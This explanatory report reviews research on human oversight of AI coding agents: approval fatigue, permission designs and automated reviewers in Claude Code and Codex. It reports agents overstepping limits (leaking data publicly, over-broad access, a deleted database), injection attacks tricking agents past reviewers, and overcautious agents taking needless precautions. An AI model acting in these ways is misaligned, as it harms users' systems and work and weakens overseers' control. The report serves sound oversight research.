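Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering work. It classes a person's involvement as low if they were active for no more than 30% of a turn. Involvement was low in 9% of turns shorter than the 90th percentile, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. This is partly because the same amount of attention is a smaller share of a longer turn. Five minutes is half of a ten-minute turn but only a twentieth of a 100-minute one. Some long turns also consisted mostly of waiting for tests to finish. The records don't show whether a user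 was interrupting or supplying more information, so they do not confirm Anthropic's finding about interruptions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for many customers. It reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

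The 97% approval rate in the OpenAI figures is not good evidence of that on its own. If 3% of requests deserved refusal and users refused exactly those, they would have made no mistakes. The contrast with plans is more informative, but it could have several causes. A plan is written in ordinary language and usually comes up once per task. Users may also reject a plan only because they want a change, whereas rejecting a command usually means that something is wrong with it.

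People also seem to have stronger opinions about plans than about how the AI carries them out. In its analysis of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Similarly, developers in the North Carolina State survey more often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%), though risky commands may be rarer.

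### Whether people notice a dangerous request

In the most direct test of attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work with Claude Code. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Approving the request did no harm, because only the text had changed.

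Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let through the other 11%. Having the testers review the 116 commands that the check missed would have added little, since they refused only six of them.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. People who know they are being evaluated, though, often take more care than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger, but the 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

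Records of real use suggest that manual approval may be less protective than the automated check. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

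People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

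Yan ran a short session and described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones and had to recognise it from its text. The difference suggests that people can refuse requests when they understand them and expect some to be bad. It does not show that the public is more vigilant than professional testers.

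### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, which psychologists call habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

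Habituation within a session cannot explain most of the testers' failures, however, because they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, not cared about the test environment, or not understood the commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who clicked through requests fastest may have reached 50 requests sooner.

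Yan's results also suggest that factors other than the number of requests affect whether people approve unwanted actions. A second group of participants set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and later received about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for people who decided on each action individually. Yet they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the other group.

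The two approval rates are not strictly comparable, because participants who chose "never" for a category did not see those requests. But the group that set rules also blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions overall, by about 20 percentage points. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this.

People may also delegate more as they repeat similar tasks. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people at an Italian university whether they would delegate a video task after seeing an AI's answer to a similar one. Over seven tasks, the odds of choosing a greater degree of delegation rose by 22% with each task, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' trust in the AI. They could not tell whether habituation,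 tiredness or learning caused the increase.

Quick approval may instead reflect learning, because somebody who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and approving it would lose the developer 3,000 minutes, the larger loss in the delivery-date example. A developer who always recognised the danger could justify spending up to 18 seconds reading each request. If they recognised it only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit would be about 2.4 seconds. The one-in-10,000 frequency is a guess, but the example shows how quick approval can be sensible when requests are hard to judge.

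Many approval requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 of them partly to requests that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even a developer who reads the request carefully could make the wrong decision.

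### A shift from approving to monitoring

Anthropic explains its February figures more favourably. It argues that experienced users stop checking every action beforehand and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This would explain why auto-approve and interruptions both increase with experience. In the North Carolina State survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

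For many tasks, it is sensible to let an agent work and step in when needed instead of approving each action. If an agent is editing code in the wrong file, a developer can stop it after a minute and undo the changes, which takes less effort than approving 30 edits. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone uses it, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the same approach may work less well elsewhere.

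But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more vigilance. A developer who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, whereas one who uses auto-approve has to interrupt it, so some of the increase may be the same corrections in a different form. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. And Anthropic's averages do not show whether the same people used auto-approve and interrupted more.

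Most user interruptions were not clearly about errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Many developers also do less monitoring than this explanation requires. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, but 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. When agents displayed their reasoning, 42% sometimes skipped it because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much information. Only 20% of the developers in the North Carolina State survey kept or checked a log of their agents' actions.

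Monitoring is least useful for actions that are both fast and irreversible, and it cannot replace deciding beforehand whether to allow them. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so even an attentive developer would probably have noticed too late.

### Settings that cover a whole session

Developers may grant broad autonomy partly because their tools make it the easiest choice. Wu and colleagues note that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. A developer who wants to stop approving routine tests may therefore also stop seeing requests to change a live system. This could help explain why autonomy varied so little between activities.

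Anthropic's settings data show how common broad permissions are in Claude Code:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any command that starts Python, and a Python script can do almost anything the user can.
- 62% of users had bypassed approval requests or chosen "don't ask again" for a command.
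- 25% of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with "python". Some users gave Codex full access to their computers to avoid interruptions.

Of the 290 reports of damaged files, 80 involved users who had turned on auto-approve, though incident reports cannot show how risky that setting is.

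Default settings also affect how to interpret the February figures. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user chose otherwise, so auto-approve could only become more common as people discovered it. Some new users may have wanted it from their first session.

Habituation, poor understanding and low stakes better explain why people approve dangerous requests that they do see, as Anthropic's testers did. Settings cannot explain those approvals. The causes can also reinforce each other. A developer tired of approving harmless commands might turn on auto-approve for the whole session, watch the agent closely for a few days, and then lose interest in that too.

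### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so researchers could test them with experiments in developers' own projects, using simulated dangers that cannot do real damage:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Randomly vary how many harmless requests come before a dangerous one | Developers miss more dangers after more requests, but improve after a break or when the requests look different |
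| Monitoring | Start a simulated harmful action during auto-approved sessions | Developers who use auto-approve notice it and stop it in time |
| Session-wide settings | Randomly give some developers a separate setting for each type of action | They grant less autonomy for dangerous actions and more for harmless ones |

The break in the first experiment would help separate habituation from learning. A developer who has stopped noticing approval requests should become more alert after a rest or a change of design, while one who has learned that requests are nearly always harmless would have no reason to.

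The second experiment would need to follow individual developers instead of comparing averages. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what each person hands over, what they check afterwards and when they take back control. These records could show whether the people who skim approval requests are also the ones who catch mistakes while the agent works. The simulated harmful actions should also vary in speed, because a developer might reliably stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong files but never stop a deletion in time.

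Yan's experiment partly tests the third explanation, and its result is discouraging. Participants set a separate rule for each of four kinds of consequence, and 31 of 35 chose "ask me" for at least three of them. However, the system was unfamiliar and they used it for only about 11 minutes. Developers who have spent months approving the same harmless commands may be more willing to decide in advance.

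Anthropic's change of default in August could help show how much of people's behaviour came from the old setting. Comparing sessions before and after the change would not be enough, because the automated check also changed which actions reached the user. Introducing the new default to randomly chosen users first would be more informative.

To interpret approval rates, researchers also need to know how many requests deserved refusal. Independent experts could judge a random sample of real requests without seeing what the user decided. If they would have refused 0.5%, a user who approved 97% was probably refusing many harmless requests, and it would be most important to check whether the user also refused the dangerous ones.

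## Using the same criteria in agent permission systems

If people approve dangerous actions out of habit, software could apply the criteria for them. A permission system decides which of an agent's actions go ahead, which need a person's approval and which it refuses outright. The main designs use different criteria, as the delivery-date example shows:

| Design | Criterion it mainly encodes | What it might do in the example |
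|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny lists | Whatever the person writing the list had in mind | Allow the test command and refuse to delete the database |
| Tool labels | Reversibility and reach | Mark the tool that looks up orders as read-only |
| Risk ratings | Reversibility, access and money | Rate the tool that rewrites orders as high-risk |
| Sandboxes | Blast radius | Give the agent a copy of the database |
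| Rollback | Reversibility | Save the old dates before changing them |
| Policies by type of change | Stakes and checkability | Require tests and a reviewer for changes to date handling |
| Learned permissions | The user's past choices | Allow commands the developer has often approved |

### Lists, labels and ratings

An allow list contains the commands an agent may run without asking, and a deny list contains those it may never run. The developer applies the criteria when writing the list, and after that the software only checks whether the text of a command matches it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" (which sends code to a shared server) doesn't apply to the same command if an option comes before "push". A rule that allows a harmless command can also allow it to run with a destructive option the developer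 never considered.

Labels describe what a tool does, however the agent words its command. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, describe four yes-or-no labels:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** the tool can remove or overwrite things as well as add them.
- **Idempotent:** it is safe to run the tool again with the same input.
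- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside systems, which may return untrustworthy content.

An application might run read-only tools automatically and show a warning before running destructive ones. By default, the standard treats unlabeled tools as destructive, though applications vary in how strictly they follow this. The tool's supplier writes the labels and could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The maintainers therefore call the labels hints and tell applications not to rely on those from untrusted suppliers.

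Deleting a file is destructive but can be undone if the file goes to a recycling bin, whereas sending an email destroys nothing but is permanent. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal for separate labels showing whether people can undo a tool's effects, whether it accesses private data and whether it can send data out. These labels would still describe each tool separately, even though a tool that searches emails is riskier in a session that also has a tool for publishing web pages.

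OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating might trigger an automatic check or a request to a person. OpenAI also recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, though reliability is not one of the four rating factors. A single rating per tool is crude, because the same refund tool might return $5 or $50,000.

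### Sandboxes, rollback and policies by type of change

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there without network access. The main advantage over lists and labels is that nobody has to foresee the particular mistake, but useful work often requires access outside the sandbox, which is the main disadvantage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

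Rollback makes an action less dangerous, so the agent needs less permission to take it. For example, Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking, for developers who prefer to review the changes afterwards. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents offer checkpoints and rollback for their other actions too, so that people don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. An agent can roll back a change to a stored delivery date, but not an email that tells a customer about it.

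*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) suggests setting the amount of checking by the type of change. A high-risk change might need automated code analysis, tests, security checks, a review by the code's owner and a trial release to a few users. A change to documentation might need far less. Pan and colleagues' four clinical tiers are similar.

These policies come closest to making checkability a rule, since they specify what evidence a change needs before release. However, Bhati reviewed other people's research and did not test the policy. The type of change can also be a misleading guide to its risk. A help page is documentation, but an error in one could promise every customer a refund the company doesn't offer.

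### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, the automated check described earlier, combines several of these designs. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on nearly every kind of account. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. The software applies fixed rules. It refuses anything on the deny list and shows an approval request for anything the user has asked to see.
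2. It lets through actions covered by narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests. It sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost anything, such as one for every command that starts Python. These apply again if the user switches to another mode.
3. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project, where the developer can review the changes later.
4. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, judges the remaining actions. It blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.
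5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

A user's request can override some blocks but not others. The classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. It blocks a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for it. A vague request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't count as asking for a force-push.

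The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left these out partly so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and found that including them made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. But without them, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

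Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode blocked when its own staff were using it. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude was about to shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The first action would have sent data to the wrong place, the second was destructive, and the third involved more access than the user requested. A rule that checked for only one of these dangers would have missed at least one of the actions.

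### The same push to a private and a public repository

A repository stores a project's code and its history. Suppose the agent has fixed the delivery-date bug and pushes the code to the company's private repository. Only colleagues can see it, and they can remove it if something is wrong. If the same command sends the code to a public repository, strangers may copy it before anyone notices, and removing it would not delete their copies. A rule that treats all pushes alike will be too strict for private repositories or too lax for public ones.

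Anthropic therefore gave the classifier rules about whether a destination is public, private or trusted. Users can also describe in ordinary language which repositories, storage and internal services they trust. Until they do, auto mode trusts only the folder and repository the agent is working in, and may block a push to another repository owned by the same company.

The classifier can still be wrong about the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address and name, or something the classifier can read in the conversation, indicate otherwise. A developer working in a public repository would be wise to mention that it is public.

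Whether an action is reversible also depends on the situation. One Git command discards every change that a developer has not yet saved to the project's history. It is harmless if there are no such changes, but it could destroy a day's work if there are. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before it judges this command.

Some evidence suggests that the extra context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on artificial examples of harmful actions, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. The share of harmful actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on examples Apollo had kept secret, so Anthropic had not simply adjusted it to a known test. The examples were designed to defeat the classifier, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

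### How well auto mode works

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has since moved to a newer model, so both figures may have changed.

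The classifier checks each action quickly, then rechecks only those it flagged. Anthropic could have made the system stricter by using the first check alone, which missed only 6.6% of the harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The security analysts described earlier would probably have preferred the stricter system, since they worried more about missed attacks than false alarms. But a coding agent takes so many actions that blocking one in 12 harmless ones would cause constant delays.

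Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 actions will include ten harmful ones. The classifier would catch about eight of these and wrongly block about 40 other actions. These false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task without interrupting the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request that Claude "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push. Judging what an action could damage may therefore be easier to automate than judging what a person has authorised.

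In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. The AI model that graded the sessions scored harm from 0 to 10:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the user's own workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a live database |
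| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

Anthropic rated severity on a scale that combines reversibility and blast radius, and counted scores of 7 or more as serious. Because the scale combines the two, a single score cannot show whether an error was widespread, permanent or both. Anthropic used a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode had less unrequested harm at every level of severity tested.

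A bigger problem is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode ones. Each mode would then have 63 sessions with serious harm, but the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode sessions could well be flagged more often if they are longer. But a longer session also gives an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode's lower percentage more impressive.

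The AI model that scored the sessions may also have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier. But the result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode is probably safer than approving requests by habit. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

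### How Codex's Auto-review compares

OpenAI released Auto-review, the AI reviewer for Codex described earlier, in April 2026. It judges Codex's requests to take actions that the sandbox does not permit. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the same actions still need approval and only the approver changes.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the AI reviewer | Reading, most edits inside the project and commands covered by narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and other rules already permit |
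| What the reviewer reads about the session | The user's messages and the agent's commands | These, plus the results of the commands and the agent's messages to the user |
| What happens after repeated refusals | Manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, but the agent's account of its work is more likely to influence the decision. A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can refuse again.

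After the seven refusals in OpenAI's set of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review generally stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval does.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would allow. But it does not show that the reviewer's approvals are safe, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

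The companies' own accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't establish which system is safer. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested whether misleading content could trick agents into harmful actions. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The gap seems to come mostly from the models. With the permission checks turned off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the harm. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

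Auto-review depends heavily on a well-designed sandbox because it never examines what happens inside it. If a developer gives Codex a folder containing the only copy of some customer records, the agent can delete them without review. When the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to add narrow exceptions, such as one extra folder or one exact command. A broad exception would remove the boundary where review takes place.

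### Google DeepMind's delegation framework

Auto mode and Auto-review judge actions one at a time, whereas Tomašev and colleagues propose starting with the task. Their eleven task characteristics are verifiability, reversibility, complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources needed, constraints, dependence on context, and subjectivity.

"Contract-first decomposition" allows a task to be delegated only when there is a precise way to verify the result. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting it until an available method, such as an automatic test, can check each part.

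Reversibility determines how the system responds when an agent fails. If the agent fails at a reversible part of a task, the system may automatically give that part to another agent. If the part is irreversible and critical, the system must stop at once or call in a person.

Criticality and reversibility affect an agent's permissions. An agent can have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it gets narrow access only when needed and only until the task ends, sometimes with a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its work passes on only the access that part requires. Very short, predictable tasks with little at stake can skip this process, which would take more effort than it saved.

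In the delivery-date example, the system would separate the code that converts dates, which tests can check, from the command that rewrites the stored orders. The agent could edit the code freely but would need approval to rewrite the orders, and would then have access to one column of the database until the job was done. If the code failed its tests, another agent could try, but if the rewrite failed halfway, the system would stop and call the developer.

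The framework is a design, so its benefits are unproven. It also depends on splitting a task until someone can check each part, which is not always possible. For example, splitting the online shop's question about late deliveries into a query, a chart and a conclusion does not make the conclusion easier to verify.

### Misunderstood tasks and wrong answers

An agent can follow every rule about actions while doing the wrong task. Suppose the developer wants delivery dates in the customer's time zone, but the agent changes the website to show everyone the warehouse's time zone. The agent edits only files inside the project, and every edit is reversible, so auto mode has no grounds to block the change. This is a serious gap, because developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often intervened when an agent misunderstood the task.

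Action rules catch some misunderstandings by accident. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible, but it would probably not block a misunderstanding that led only to harmless-looking edits.

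The rules are also poor at recognising work that is hard to check. An agent that counts returned orders only reads the database, so a label or risk rating would class the query as safe. But a count that omits the breakdown by product could lead the shop to pay for a courier it does not need. The damage comes from a person acting on the answer, which the permission system cannot control.

Developers seem to want more than safe actions. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy and sorted the 175 usable answers into overlapping categories:

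| What developers wanted | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work, including agents that check their own results | 66% |
| Agents that show what they are doing and why | 35% |
| Limits, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data | 34% |
| Ways to contain or undo mistakes | 19% |

Permission systems mainly address the last two rows. Better permissions could help indirectly with the others, since an unreliable agent is easier to tolerate when it can do little damage, but the developer still has to find and correct its mistakes.

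### When agents are too cautious

Encoding the criteria could also make agents waste time on unnecessary precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency with 200 pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by one fact that makes a particular precaution unnecessary. For example, backing up a file is sensible if it is the only copy, but pointless if the project can regenerate it.

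They ran eight models in Claude Code or Codex, for a total of 9,600 attempts. Even when the evidence was available, the models took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of attempts. How much the evidence helped depended on what it was:

| Why the precaution was unnecessary | Attempts with the precaution when this evidence was missing | When it was present |
|---|---|---|
| The problem could not occur | 39.2% | 30.2% |
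| Another person or system was responsible for it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user had set a limit, such as how many tests to run | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user had accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Agents responded much better to a limit or decision in the user's instructions than to facts they had to apply themselves. For example, a developer can ask for one run of the tests instead of expecting the agent to notice that another system will run them again.

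Twenty experienced developers rated 800 successful attempts, and their satisfaction was 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale when the agent had taken unnecessary precautions. They would have accepted 38% of the overcautious results as they were, compared with 78% of the others. Models that performed better on the tasks did not clearly take fewer unnecessary precautions, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

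*ParanoiaEval* shows that the right precaution can depend on a single fact. A rule that made agents back up everything before a change would protect the stored delivery dates, but it would also produce many unnecessary copies of files. The paper tested the agents' own caution, so it does not show how often permission systems block actions needlessly.

### Learning from past approvals

A permission system could avoid some needless requests by learning what a user normally allows. Claude Code has a command that comes close to this. It examines the project, the user's existing allow rules, and the destinations and command names from the agent's recent sessions. It then drafts a list of trusted destinations, and sometimes new rules, and the user accepts or discards the whole draft.

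Past approvals are a reasonable source for learning facts, such as which repositories belong to the company, but they are much weaker evidence of what is safe. Since users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, a system that approved everything would match their choices 97% of the time. It would also have matched most of the testers' decisions about dangerous commands. A system trained to imitate approvals could therefore look accurate while copying users' habit of approving almost everything, which it was supposed to correct.

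Anthropic's design partly guards against this. The built-in rules against destructive actions normally stay in force, and after the draft is saved, the software offers to remove rules that automatically approve destructive commands. But a user who skims approval requests may also skim the draft, and a careless choice would then affect every later session. Even the classifier sometimes gives past approvals too much weight. Anthropic found that some of its misses happened because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

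Refusals and reversals would probably be better evidence than approvals. A developer who rejects a command, interrupts the agent or undoes a change has usually noticed a problem, whereas one who approves a command may just want to get on with their work. Refusals and reversals are rare, so a system would need a long time to learn from one person. A team could pool its members' data if they agree on what agents should be allowed to do.

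### Confirming intent and setting team defaults

Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking about individual actions later. In their survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Asking often takes less time than the mistake it prevents would waste. If a question takes the developer one minute to answer and a misunderstanding would waste an hour, asking saves time on average when the chance of a misunderstanding is above about 1.7%.

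Claude Code's plan mode already works roughly this way. The agent studies the project and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. The user can then switch to auto mode to carry it out. This division makes sense because people seem to scrutinise plans more than commands, and fatigue doesn't affect the classifier that checks commands. A user who goes straight to auto mode loses some of this protection, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An approved plan can still contain a mistake in its details, so someone still has to check the result.

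Wu and colleagues suggest that when an action needs approval, the system should show which files or data it would change and keep a record that people can review later. Developers who inspected diffs were stricter about dangerous actions, possibly because they had something concrete to examine. No one has yet tested whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident.

They also advise teams to agree on permissions, because how much autonomy agents get depends so much on the individual developer. A team might let agents edit code and run tests freely, require approval for changes to customers' orders, and forbid agents to delete backups. It should also decide who checks the effects of the actions it allows. The team can choose a shared default before anyone is tired or in a hurry, though this does not guarantee good rules.

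The software has to enforce the team's most important rules. In auto mode, a developer can add a personal exception that overrides some of the organisation's instructions to the classifier. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to put any action an agent must never take on a centrally managed deny list, which developers cannot override.
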